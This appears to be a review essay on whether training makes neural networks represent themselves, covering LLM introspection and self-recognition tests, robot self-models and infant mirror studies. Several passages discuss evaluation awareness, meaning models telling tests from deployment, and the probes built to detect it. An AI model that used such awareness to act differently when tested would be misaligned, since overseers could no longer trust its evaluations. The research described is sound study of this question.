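# When training causes neural networks to represent themselves

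## What counts as a model of oneself, and how it is detected

A self-model is information inside a system about the system itself, which the system uses to predict or to act. Roboticists have built machines with self-models since at least 2006. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, now describe themselves fluently. Researchers disagree about whether these descriptions reflect anything inside the networks and, if so, which part of training produces it. The dispute is relevant to situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is, how it was made and its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge.

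A small experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) shows the difficulty. Two language models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, gave similar-sounding replies to the same question. Each model then continued from its own reply and from the other's. Each was more confident when continuing its own, meaning that it spread its probability over fewer possible next words (lower entropy).

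This doesn't establish that Llama recognises itself. A model assigns high probability to text it wrote, more or less by construction, and unsurprising input could make its next prediction more confident even if nothing in the network stands for "me". What would show that a model represents itself?

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a usable standard for when an internal state R represents a feature z. R represents z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour concerning z, and R helps cause that behaviour. "Information" here means mutual information, I(R,z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H is entropy. It measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about R. Carrying information is not enough for representation. A street map carries information about the printer's ink stock, but it does not represent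 the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. For a self-model, z is a fact about the system itself. Llama's extra confidence shows that something in the computation correlates with authorship, but not which internal state does so or whether the network uses that state as information about itself.

### Four objects of self-knowledge

A system could have information about itself of four sorts, and the evidence treats them differently:

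- identity: what it is, and in a language model's case what the word "I" refers to
- situation: where it is running and what people are doing with it, for example testing it
- behaviour: what it tends to do
- current state: what is going on inside it at the moment

Identity is less obvious for software than for animals. "I" could mean a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), one running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. Deleting a saved copy destroys some of these but not others. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on plain statements of one or another of these definitions. Before that training, the models accepted an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. After it, models that learned to identify with their weights did so in 70% of responses, while models that learned to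 identify with a single running process never did.

Knowledge of one's situation seems to develop separately from other kinds of self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, none newer than 2025, and gave part of the test to 36 people. The median model beat the human groups on only one ability, judging whether a piece of text came from an evaluation, from deployment or from some other stage of a model's life. Most models did markedly worse than people at knowing the limits of their own knowledge and at monitoring their own reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with *Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), which orders self-knowledge in five levels, from recognising that one is an AI up to predicting one's own behaviour. *Position* argues for this order but does not measure it. Models have already shown some of the top level without any sign of having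 reached the strategic level below it. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model that, after training on insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure".

Behaviour and current state are the easiest pair to confuse. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained models to make choices by weighing attributes in randomly assigned proportions. The models' reports of those proportions correlated with the ones driving their choices (r = 0.54 and 0.50), while models without the training could not guess them. But the training may also have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then looked up without monitoring a decision in progress. Lindsey makes the same distinction in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026): a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based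 language model" may be right only because its developers trained it to use those words.

### How training could produce a self-model

Training changes a network's weights θ in small steps, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, a measure of error on the data at hand, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. These steps favour a representation of oneself only if it lowers the loss on the data the system meets, or if it is linked to another representation that does, so being true is not enough. For any proposed self-model, we should therefore ask on which data having it would reduce the error.

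Sometimes designers build the self-model in. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) surveys a line of robotics research in which a robot learns a predictive model of its own body and uses it to plan or to recover from damage. Most of these robots keep the model separate from the rest of the controller, so nobody needs to search for it.

A designer can instead write self-prediction into the loss. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) trained networks to classify images or text while predicting the activations, or internal activity levels, of some of their own layers. The loss combined classification error and self-prediction error, each with an adjustable weight. A network can reduce its self-prediction error by becoming easier to predict, and several measures of the networks' complexity did fall.

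The disputed cases are those in which a self-model would be a by-product of training for something else. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn in place and hop, in rotation. Its controller had no part designed for self-modelling. One group of neurons changed much less than the others at each switch of task, and damaging it hurt the learning of a new behaviour more than damaging other neurons did. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call this group a minimal self because all the tasks have the body in common. But the tasks also shared a floor and the same simulated physics, so stability alone does not show that these neurons encode the body.

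In language models, too, most self-knowledge would have to be a by-product, and the stages of training exert different pressures. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and intermediate versions of the model from every stage. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by training the network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The network's predictions never alter the text that follows, so, as G. and Lindsey point out, training does not reward it for modeling the consequences of its outputs.

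Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on responses it generates itself. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes Olmo 3's version as two linked jobs, a generator that runs the model to write responses and a trainer that updates the weights according to how those responses scored.

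Training text is on-policy if the model itself produced it and off-policy otherwise. Pretraining is off-policy, and SFT and DPO usually are too. RL of the kind just described is on-policy, so it is the stage where a model could most plainly benefit from representing its own tendencies. Comparisons between stages still need some care. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of Olmo 3's base training, so even the base model had been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

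### Four kinds of test, and how each goes wrong

The easiest test is self-report, which means asking the model about itself. It typically goes wrong when the model gives a plausible answer based on evidence that anyone could see. In work that *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reviews, for instance, models reported their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature, and one that had written a "factual" sentence a low one, whatever the true setting. A different model, shown the same prompt and sentence, could infer the temperature just as well. Self-report can also miss an ability that the model has. In the training runs of *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), faithful reports appeared abruptly, long after the ability they described, so the absence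 of a report is weak evidence that there is nothing to report. Self-reports also depend on the format of the conversation. *As a Language Model* (2026) traces a switch in how models talk about themselves to the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

In a stricter test, the model predicts its own behaviour and the prediction is compared with what it actually does. A correct prediction may still come from general knowledge about AI rather than self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how twelve model configurations behaved in nine evaluations, including how often a model dropped a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back. Each model then predicted its own rates.

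| What the prediction rests on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", same items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, same items | +0.35 |

Asking models about themselves added nothing, although some tests did have model-specific behavior to detect. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliable variation specific to one model ranged from about 0.04 on capability tests to about 0.97 on some tests of tool-using agents. The failure on the agent tests counts for less, however, because the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, which made forecasting hard. The comparison with outsiders is still worth keeping, because a system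 has privileged access to a fact about itself only if an observer with the same evidence could not infer it just as well.

Other tests use a network's internal activity rather than what the model says. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher fits to this activity. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the model, records the activations h at some layer, and finds weights w and a constant b such that the sign of w·h + b gives the label. If the sign also predicts the label for new inputs, the layer carries information about whatever the label marks. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that one can view probing as estimating mutual information, but mutual information is only the first of Yetman's conditions.

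The most common problem with probes is that the label correlates with something else in the data. Several groups have used probes to look for evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that concerns whether the model is being tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the standard way, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. She then rewrote chat requests in the layout of a benchmark, and the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Training on data that included both purposes in both formats cut the error to 7.2%, but the new probe had seen all four sources of prompts in training and may have learned to tell the sources apart. Matching the wording of prompts also helps. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style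 and length and differ only in whether they suggest a test. However, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that the directions from two framings of the same concept are far less aligned than those from two samples of a single framing.

A network may make no use of information that a probe correctly reads from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates this with image models that count objects. Some late activity revealed the count to a probe but had no influence on the answer, while some earlier activity influenced the answer but revealed little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split the activity read by a truthfulness probe for the model Gemma-2-9B into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing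 the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This was one model on one narrow task, but the gap is wide enough to make a probing result alone weak evidence for a self-model.

To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activity and observe the effect. A common way is to add a steering vector, a direction v, to the activations with some strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. Subtracting the activity under one condition from the activity under another gives such a direction. Concept injection adds the vector for a known concept and asks the model whether it notices anything. G. and Lindsey could read a model's own uncertainty from its activations with a probe-like analysis. But steering along that representation across a range of 0.93 units moved the actual uncertainty by only 0.04 to 0.06,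 so the output hardly depended on it.

Interventions can also give positive results. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system instruction. In 13 of 25 models, the internal activity carried a mark that distinguished the model's own message. Seven of the 13 could identify which messages were theirs. The other six did not use the mark to answer, though it did shift their next-word predictions. No model without the mark recognised its own messages. Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models that recognised their messages. Erasing it cut the rate of "you wrote this" answers to 7% or less, and copying it onto a user's message made the models claim that message more often, though in some cases only slightly. This comes close to meeting all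 of Yetman's conditions. However, the mark tracks the role that the chat template assigns, regardless of who wrote the words, so it is not the same thing as Llama's extra confidence in its own prose.

Interventions can mislead because the edited network may no longer be working normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a state at a distance of r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Such an edit can activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and these can produce the behaviour the researcher hoped to see. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked for this problem and found that the edited activity stayed within its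 normal range. The same edit one position later disturbed the network about as much but restored none of the model's stated confidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that even a clean steering result shows only how to control a behaviour, and that further evidence is needed to show that the network itself computes with the concept in question.

None of these tests measures consciousness. Li, Xu and colleagues offer their benchmark scores as a practical proxy for it, but a score for recognising one's own text is compatible with any view about whether the system has experiences. Li, Li and colleagues set subjective experience aside because there is no accepted external test for it. The question here is also limited to what information a system has about itself and how it uses that information.

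There are four competing explanations of where such information comes from. The first is that self-models arise from controlling a body, because an agent that moves has to predict the effects of its movements. The second is that they arise from the training objective, with or without a body, because a network will represent itself when that lowers its loss. The third is that language models get information about themselves from text, both the human writing about AI in pretraining and the descriptions that developers add later. The fourth, sceptical view is that general knowledge of AI systems and surface cues together explain the evidence without any self-model.

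## The view that self-models come from controlling a body

Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, has spent two decades building robots that learn models of their own bodies, and he suspects that self-awareness in humans has a similar origin. He argues that a self-model is useful because an agent can reuse it. An agent that moves faces many tasks in many places, and its body is the one thing present in all of them. If it learns every task from scratch, it has to relearn the length of its legs and the strength of its motors each time, along with whatever the task requires. If it models its body separately, it only has to learn these things once. It can also test a movement in the model before making it, which is especially useful when a bad movement means a fall. An article from Columbia Engineering quotes Lipson calling self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though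 "trivial compared to that of humans".

Lipson's robots give good evidence that self-models are useful. It is less clear that they show where self-models come from.

### How a robot learns to predict itself

The basic tool is a forward model, a learned predictor of what a system will sense after it takes a given action. A robot can learn one and plan with it as follows:

1. The robot sends random commands to its motors, which roboticists call motor babbling. At each step t it records its state s_t, the command a_t and the state that follows, s_{t+1}.
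2. A network f takes s_t and a_t and outputs a guess at s_{t+1}. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖², averaged over the recordings.
3. To plan, the robot's computer feeds each guess back into f as the next state, together with another candidate command. This produces a predicted trajectory while the robot stands still.
4. The computer scores many such trajectories against the task, and the robot carries out the best one.

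The training data contain no task, so the same f can serve for any task whose score depends on the predicted states.

*A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes a four-jointed arm that Lipson and his student Robert Kwiatkowski trained on random movement, without giving it equations of physics or a description of its shape. The arm recorded about 1,000 random trajectories of 100 points each, and after less than 35 hours of training its self-model agreed with the physical arm to within about four centimetres. The arm picked up objects and dropped them into a container every time when it could correct its position between steps, and 44% of the time when it had to rely on the self-model alone. Such a gap is expected, because each prediction starts from the previous one and small errors build up. Kwiatkowski and Lipson then swapped in a deformed part to imitate damage. The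 arm detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed its tasks with little loss of performance.

### How much the designers supplied

Lipson's robots differ widely in how much of the body their designers described in advance. He and two co-workers at Cornell University built the earliest, a four-legged machine, in 2006. It started with a physics simulator and the assumption that its body was a flat arrangement of eight limbs, and it had to find out which limb was attached to which. After each movement, a program searched for 15 candidate bodies that would explain the readings from two tilt sensors. It then chose the next movement to make the candidates' predictions differ as much as possible, so that the result would distinguish between them.

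After 16 movements this procedure found the right layout in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 or 8 when the movements were random. The robot then lost the lower part of one leg. Starting from its best model, the program estimated the leg's new length with an average error of 2.2 cm and produced a different gait that kept the robot moving forward. At this stage the program could change only the sizes of the limbs, so the designers had in effect specified the kind of damage in advance.

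Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, did without the simulator. They also didn't want to decide in advance which part of the body to model, since a robot that can predict only the position of its gripper may still hit something with its elbow. Their network takes a point in space X and a set of joint angles A, and outputs the distance from X to the surface of the robot. To touch a ball, the robot's computer adjusts A by gradient descent until the distance from the robot to points on the ball is about zero. To avoid an obstacle, it rejects any A that brings the body too close to it.

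Training required joint readings and five calibrated depth cameras around the arm, which recorded 7,888 random poses. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In 100 simulated tasks with an obstacle, the planner returned 95 paths that it predicted to be safe, and 92 of those were safe. Chen and colleagues then unplugged a motor on the real arm. The arm no longer matched the model's prediction, and working backwards from the camera data showed that one joint was stuck at 90 degrees. Fifty new observations were enough to update the model.

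This robot also provides some direct evidence for reuse. Chen and colleagues took the part of the network that processes joint angles and trained a small addition to predict the position of the gripper. Its error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for the same design trained from scratch.

*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) replaced the five depth cameras with a single ordinary camera. Its network learns which points in space the arm occupies by predicting the arm's silhouette, using 10,000 small images for training and validation. A real arm used this model to trace a spiral in the air and steer around obstacles at known positions. After the researchers fitted a bent link, retraining the network on new images made its predictions match the arm again.

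Hu and colleagues built the rotations of the first two joints into their equations, although they say that the method removes the need for prior knowledge of how the robot moves. They also supplied the joint readings and the camera's position, painted the arm black and blue, and filmed it against a plain background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tests the same method in cluttered, noisy scenes, with an added step to clean up the images.

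Another weakness, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured accuracy only on flat images. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, point out that a good fit to images does not show that a model has the geometry of movement right. Their own model represents each joint's axis explicitly and estimates it from a few measured positions of the arm's tip. On a real six-axis arm, its median error in predicting the tip's position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the arm's standard model even after calibration. So one of the most recent robots in this field gains accuracy from more built-in structure, which is sensible engineering but leaves less for the robot to discover about itself.

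### Whether a self-model pays more in a complex body

If self-models are useful because they spare a learner from relearning its body, they should be more useful when the body is more complex. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six simulated robots with different numbers of degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways a body can move.

They compared two ways of using the same amount of data. In one, a model-free learner used the data to learn directly which actions bring reward. In the other, they trained a self-model on recordings of random movement, then let a learner practise inside it with no further data from the simulator. Both learners used PPO, a standard RL algorithm. The self-model supplied only the predicted states, and the researchers supplied the true reward. They expressed the benefit as the self-model learner's performance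 as a percentage of the model-free learner's.

With 1,000 samples, a straight-line fit to degrees of freedom accounted for 90% of the variation in benefit (R² = 0.90), though the graph's caption gives 10 samples rather than 1,000. The four-legged robot also learned to jump inside the self-model it had used for walking, without collecting new data. On a real robot with 12 motors, using 6,000 samples, the self-model brought an improvement of 3,000%, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues say is within the range the simulations predicted.

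That R² is imprecise because it comes from only six bodies. A conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.99. The bodies also differ in more than their degrees of freedom; a humanoid, for example, falls over much more easily than a four-legged machine. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute 90% of the improvement purely to complexity, but a correlation can't establish that.

The use of percentages is a bigger problem. If the self-model learner scores S and the model-free learner scores B, the benefit is 100 × S/B, which grows without limit as B approaches zero. Suppose one robot walks three metres with a self-model and one metre without, and another walks three metres with a self-model and ten centimetres without. The benefit is 300% for the first robot and 3,000% for the second, although the self-models did equally well. A model-free learner with little data will score close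 to zero on a complex body, so the measure would tend to rise with complexity even if the self-models got no better. On the real robot, the learner without a self-model never walked forward.

The model-free learner was also a weak baseline. PPO learns from fresh experience and makes little use of old recordings, and 1,000 samples is very few for it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave it up to a million elsewhere in the same work. Both learners had the same amount of data, but the one with a self-model could also practice on as many imagined steps as the computer had time to generate. An algorithm that stores and replays its experience would have been a fairer comparison. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues replaced RL on the real robot with a simple generator of rhythmic leg movements, the self-model still helped, but less.

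A system with no body also suggests that how useful a self-model appears depends on what it is compared with. The network in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* does something like motor babbling by disabling or replacing its own units, observing how its performance changes and learning to predict the effects of changes it has not tried. Choosing changes with the help of these predictions gave an average shortfall from the best choice of 0.26, compared with 0.38 for choosing at random. But it did not significantly beat a policy that remembered how earlier changes had turned out.

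It remains plausible that self-models help more in complex bodies, particularly when data are scarce. The linear relationship and the size of the effect are much less certain.

### Usefulness and origin

The main objection to the body view is that all of these robots had a separate network trained only to predict the body. The results show that a self-model helps a system that has one, but not that learning to control a body produces one. Giving a network self-prediction as an extra training task wouldn't show that either.

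Even a dedicated loss did not always produce a self-model. Early in training, Hu and colleagues' network tended to get stuck predicting an entirely black image, because most pixels in every picture were black. They had to restart failed runs and begin training on the middle of the image, where the arm covered a larger share of the pixels.

Recovering from damage does not strictly require a self-model either. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) divides existing methods into self-modelling and control-adaptation. In control-adaptation, the robot searches directly for a way of acting that works, without first modelling its body. Self-modelling can handle very large changes, whereas control-adaptation often relies on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulated version. A learner that meets only mild damage might therefore never need a self-model.

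A possible reply from Lipson's group is that evolution could have played the designer's role. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that simple organisms can get by with one large model of their behaviour that mixes body and task. Complex organisms with many tasks would learn faster by separating the two, so natural selection would favour those that did. This is a reasonable hypothesis about animals, although a comparison of six simulated robots is weak evidence for it. It also leaves open whether ordinary task training encourages artificial networks to form self-models. The best way to find out is to look inside agents that were not explicitly trained to model themselves.

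### What agents learn when nobody asks for a self-model

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues used RL to train simulated agents to reach a given point in digital copies of real houses. The agents could not see or feel anything. At each step they received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. They were rewarded only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it. They reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never entered, while agents without memory almost never reached it.

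Wijmans and colleagues then trained separate networks, or decoders, to read information from the agents' memory:

| What the decoder reads | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Where the free floor space is (overlap with the true map) | 32.5% | 12.5% from an untrained agent's memory |
| Whether the last action ended in a collision | 98% correct | 50% by guessing |
| Where the agent was 100 steps ago | 1.0 m error | 3.2 m from the memory of an unrelated trip |

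The floor plan is information about the house rather than the agent, and a further experiment suggests that much of the rest is too. Wijmans and colleagues copied an agent's final memory into another agent and sent that agent on the same trip. The first agent's paths were 62.9% as efficient as the shortest route, and the second agent's were 85.0%. The second agent cut out the detours and took shortcuts through places where the first had never been. The memory was useful to it because both agents had to cross the same house. Even the record of the agent's own past positions was worse for detours that had led nowhere.

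The collision result comes closer to a self-model. The agents had no sense of touch, so they could detect a collision only by comparing their actual movement with the movement expected from a forward step. Forward models are used for this kind of comparison. Ten of the 3,072 neurons were enough to detect collisions with 96% accuracy. But the expectation is very simple, since an unobstructed step forward always covers 25 cm. There was also hardly any body to model, since each agent was a cylinder with four possible actions.

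Having a body and a task does not reliably produce even a map. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the decoding on agents with a depth camera, the maps decoded from the trained agent's memory were slightly less accurate than those from an untrained agent's on one measure (40.1% against 42.9%) and more accurate on another (61.8% against 53.1%). They suspect that maps develop only when the task has no easier solution. A depth camera lets an agent see the walls in front of it, so it has less need to remember where they are.

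They also trained blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents learned the shortest routes there but failed every time in a new house. With only one house, training can store the routes in an agent's weights, so the agent doesn't need to find anything out during a trip.

The same reasoning applies to bodies, which is awkward for Lipson's argument. He stresses that the body is what stays the same, but a network may not need to represent something that never changes. Yetman's standard uses mutual information, and if z is a constant, knowing it tells us nothing about an internal state R, so H(R|z) = H(R) and I(R,z) = 0. A controller can be perfectly adapted to legs of a certain length without any of its activity carrying information about their length. We should expect its activity to carry information about what varies, such as posture, damage or an unfamiliar load.

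*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) offers a partial test of this prediction. It compares controllers for a two-legged robot, some of which trained while the robot's physical properties varied. A decoder could estimate the centre of mass of the robot's pelvis from the memory of those controllers with an average error of 30.8%, compared with 62.4% for controllers that trained without the variation. This fits the prediction, but for most of the other properties the variation made no difference. The paper's explanation is that the memory retains enough recent history for a decoder to estimate a property, whether or not encoding that property was useful during training.

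Jhunjhunwala and colleagues looked for a representation of the body in the part of a robot's network that stays constant as its behaviour changes. They trained a four-legged robot to alternate between walking, turning and hopping, and found a stable group of neurons that changed by 16.9 percentage points less than the others at each switch. This finding is the most direct answer so far to the objection that designers put the self-model in. In control copies trained on a single behaviour for the same number of phases, the group stayed small and stood out much less from the rest of the network. They found the same pattern in a six-legged robot and in an arm that learned tasks such as hammering and closing a window.

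But the stable group had only a small effect on learning. When the robot learned a new behaviour, freezing the group instead of an equal number of other neurons gave a median advantage of 1.6%. Damaging the group instead of other neurons gave a median disadvantage of 0.6%. When Jhunjhunwala and colleagues resampled the data, these differences kept their direction in 92.7% and 91.3% of cases, or in over 99% when they ranked results within each type of switch. The effects are therefore probably real, but they are smaller than a core model of the body should produce.

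The shared floor and physics also remain a problem, since Jhunjhunwala and colleagues kept gravity, friction and limb masses constant. A better test would lengthen a leg partway through training in some runs and change the floor's friction in others. If the stable neurons encode the body, the longer leg should disturb them more than the change in friction does.

The best causal evidence comes from an agent that barely has a body. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The agent had no built-in model of the game, yet its internal activity contained plans. In one case it evaluated a promising route, found that it would fail and formed a longer one. Altering these plans steered the agent's behaviour, so the network was using them.

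A plan is information about what the agent will do, so by that measure the Sokoban agent has a small self-model of its behaviour. This partly supports the body view. Learning to control something produced information about the agent without explicit training to represent it, but the agent controlled only a token on a grid, with no limbs or motors to learn about.

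## What infants and animals need in order to recognise themselves

The designers of Lipson's robots gave them a separate network for modelling their bodies. Most children in Western studies recognise themselves in a mirror by the age of two without anyone adding such a network, and at least some apes do so too. Psychologists have studied which experiences come before this, and in a few cases they have changed those experiences to see the effect. Their results partly support Lipson's emphasis on the body, but an animal can receive the relevant signals for years without using them to recognise itself.

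### Two signals that come with a body

When an infant kicks, it feels the movement through its muscles and joints, a sense called proprioception. If it is watching its leg, it also sees the movement. The sight and the feeling match in timing, direction and force, and nothing else in the room matches the feeling so closely. A mobile over the cot swings when the infant bats it, but at its own rhythm, and a mother responds to a smile in her own way and time.

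A contingency is a relationship between what one does and what one then senses. An infant could use contingency to sort what it sees into self and world. It could treat whatever follows its felt movements almost perfectly as its body, and whatever follows them loosely or not at all as something else. It needs no label for this, because the match itself is the evidence.

In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) tested whether infants can detect the match between the movements they feel and the movements they see. They sat each infant in front of two televisions for four minutes. One showed the infant's own legs live, and the other usually showed a recording of a different infant's legs. Filming only the legs removed eye contact as a clue, and every infant wore yellow booties. In three of the four experiments,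 a tray and a bib hid the infants' legs from them, so they could not compare their legs with those on the screen by sight.

| Infants | Own legs | What the second screen showed | Share of looking at the second screen | Infants who looked at it more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, aged 5 months | visible | another infant | 65% | 16 |
| 20, aged 5 months | hidden | another infant | 66% | 17 |
| 20, aged 5 months | hidden | the same infant, filmed earlier | 69% | 18 |
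| 29, aged 3 months | hidden | another infant | 47% | no overall preference |

The third experiment is the most informative. The infants wore the same clothes on both screens, so they could not use appearance to tell the live image from the recording. They may have been bored with the live image because they had already watched their legs live while the researchers made the recording, but they still had to tell the two images apart to show that boredom.

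The three-month-olds' results are harder to interpret. Of the 29 infants, 14 strongly favoured their own legs and 12 strongly favoured the other infant's. Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants of this age are shifting their interest from themselves to others. They acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if each baby preferred to look to one side.

An infant could tell the screens apart without recognising itself on either of them. It might find one pattern predictable and therefore dull. Bahrick and Watson say that they cannot tell from their results which explanation is correct.

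Touch supplies another signal. When an infant touches its own cheek, the hand and the cheek both feel contact at once. When someone else touches the cheek, or the infant's hand touches a toy, the infant feels contact in only one place. Double touch happens only when the infant touches its own body, so again the infant needs no label. Infants also get plenty of practice. *Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self* describes infants a few weeks old who touched about twenty areas of their bodies with each hand.

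*Differential rooting response by neonates* (Rochat and Hespos, 1997) tested whether double touch affects rooting, the reflex in which a baby turns towards a touch on the cheek with its mouth open. Five newborns rooted more when an experimenter touched them than when they touched themselves, while eleven four-week-olds did the opposite. Rochat and Hespos take both patterns as evidence that infants distinguish the two kinds of touch. But a hypothesis that either pattern would support is easy to confirm, and five newborns is a very small sample.

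The newest attempt has similar problems. Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, expected 27 premature babies to respond more to a doctor's finger than to their own hand. Instead, they opened their mouths or stuck out their tongues 35.7% of the time when touched by their own hand and 24.9% of the time when touched by the finger. Three other measures showed no significant difference. The babies may have been responding to the difference in touch, because the doctor had to guide their hands and slid them along the cheek, but touched the corner of the mouth lightly with the finger. The team also added ten infants after the first 19 gave a result close to the threshold for significance, which makes a false positive more likely.

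*Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* (Rochat, 2019) argues that infants are not born confused about the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. The touch studies are too small to settle whether this is true, but there is much stronger evidence that five-month-olds detect contingency.

### The mirror mark test

The best-known test of self-recognition requires more than this. In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days; *Simian Selves* records that there were four of them, all born in the wild. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but after a few days they began using it to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put red, odourless dye on one eyebrow and the opposite ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until he brought the mirror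 back. They then reached for the marks, and some sniffed their fingers. Macaque monkeys given the same procedure never did this.

Beulah Amsterdam published a version of the mirror test for children in 1972, using rouge on the nose. According to Gallup, Anderson and Shillito's *The Mirror Test*, the first children pass at around 18 months and most pass by two years. Chimpanzees vary more. Anderson and Gallup's *Mirror self-recognition* cites a study of 92 captive chimpanzees in which only one of the 46 aged two to six recognised itself. Signs of recognition were most common between the ages of eight and 15.

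A chimpanzee that passes the mirror test has linked an image to its own body well enough to guide its hand to a spot it cannot see directly. It could have made this link by learning at the mirror that the image moves whenever it moves, and Gallup's animals had ten days in which to do so. Gallup and colleagues argue that the chimpanzee must already have a sense of self, since otherwise it could not know whom it was looking at, but this doesn't follow if it could learn the link from movement.

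The psychologist Cecilia Heyes denied even the more modest claim. She argued in the 1990s that the chimpanzees touched their faces more in front of the mirror only because the anaesthetic was wearing off. Gallup and colleagues give a fairly convincing reply. Chimpanzees tested later touched the marked eyebrow and ear but hardly ever the unmarked ones. Their interest was also strongest as soon as the mirror appeared, whereas recovery from an anaesthetic should have produced a gradual rise.

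Failing the mark test is less informative than passing it, because an animal may recognise itself and not care about the mark. Researchers often check whether it cares by putting a second mark on the wrist, where the animal can see it without a mirror. Gorillas in several studies inspected the wrist mark and ignored the one on the head, so indifference to marks does not explain their failure.

The test also does not measure consciousness. *Through the looking glass* notes that carrion crows fail it even though they show behavioural and neural signs of conscious perception like those researchers look for in humans.

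### Self-knowledge in parts

Two well-known classifications separate what the mark test measures from other kinds of self-knowledge. In 1988, the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five kinds: ecological (the body acting in its surroundings), interpersonal (oneself interacting with someone else), extended (one's past and expected future), private (experiences nobody else has) and conceptual (beliefs about what sort of person one is).

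In Rochat's 2003 scheme, an infant first distinguishes its own movements from other events, then learns how its body is placed relative to other things. Next it identifies its mirror image as itself, which is what the mark test checks for. Later it recognises itself in photographs and old videos, and finally it thinks about how it looks to others, which makes embarrassment possible.

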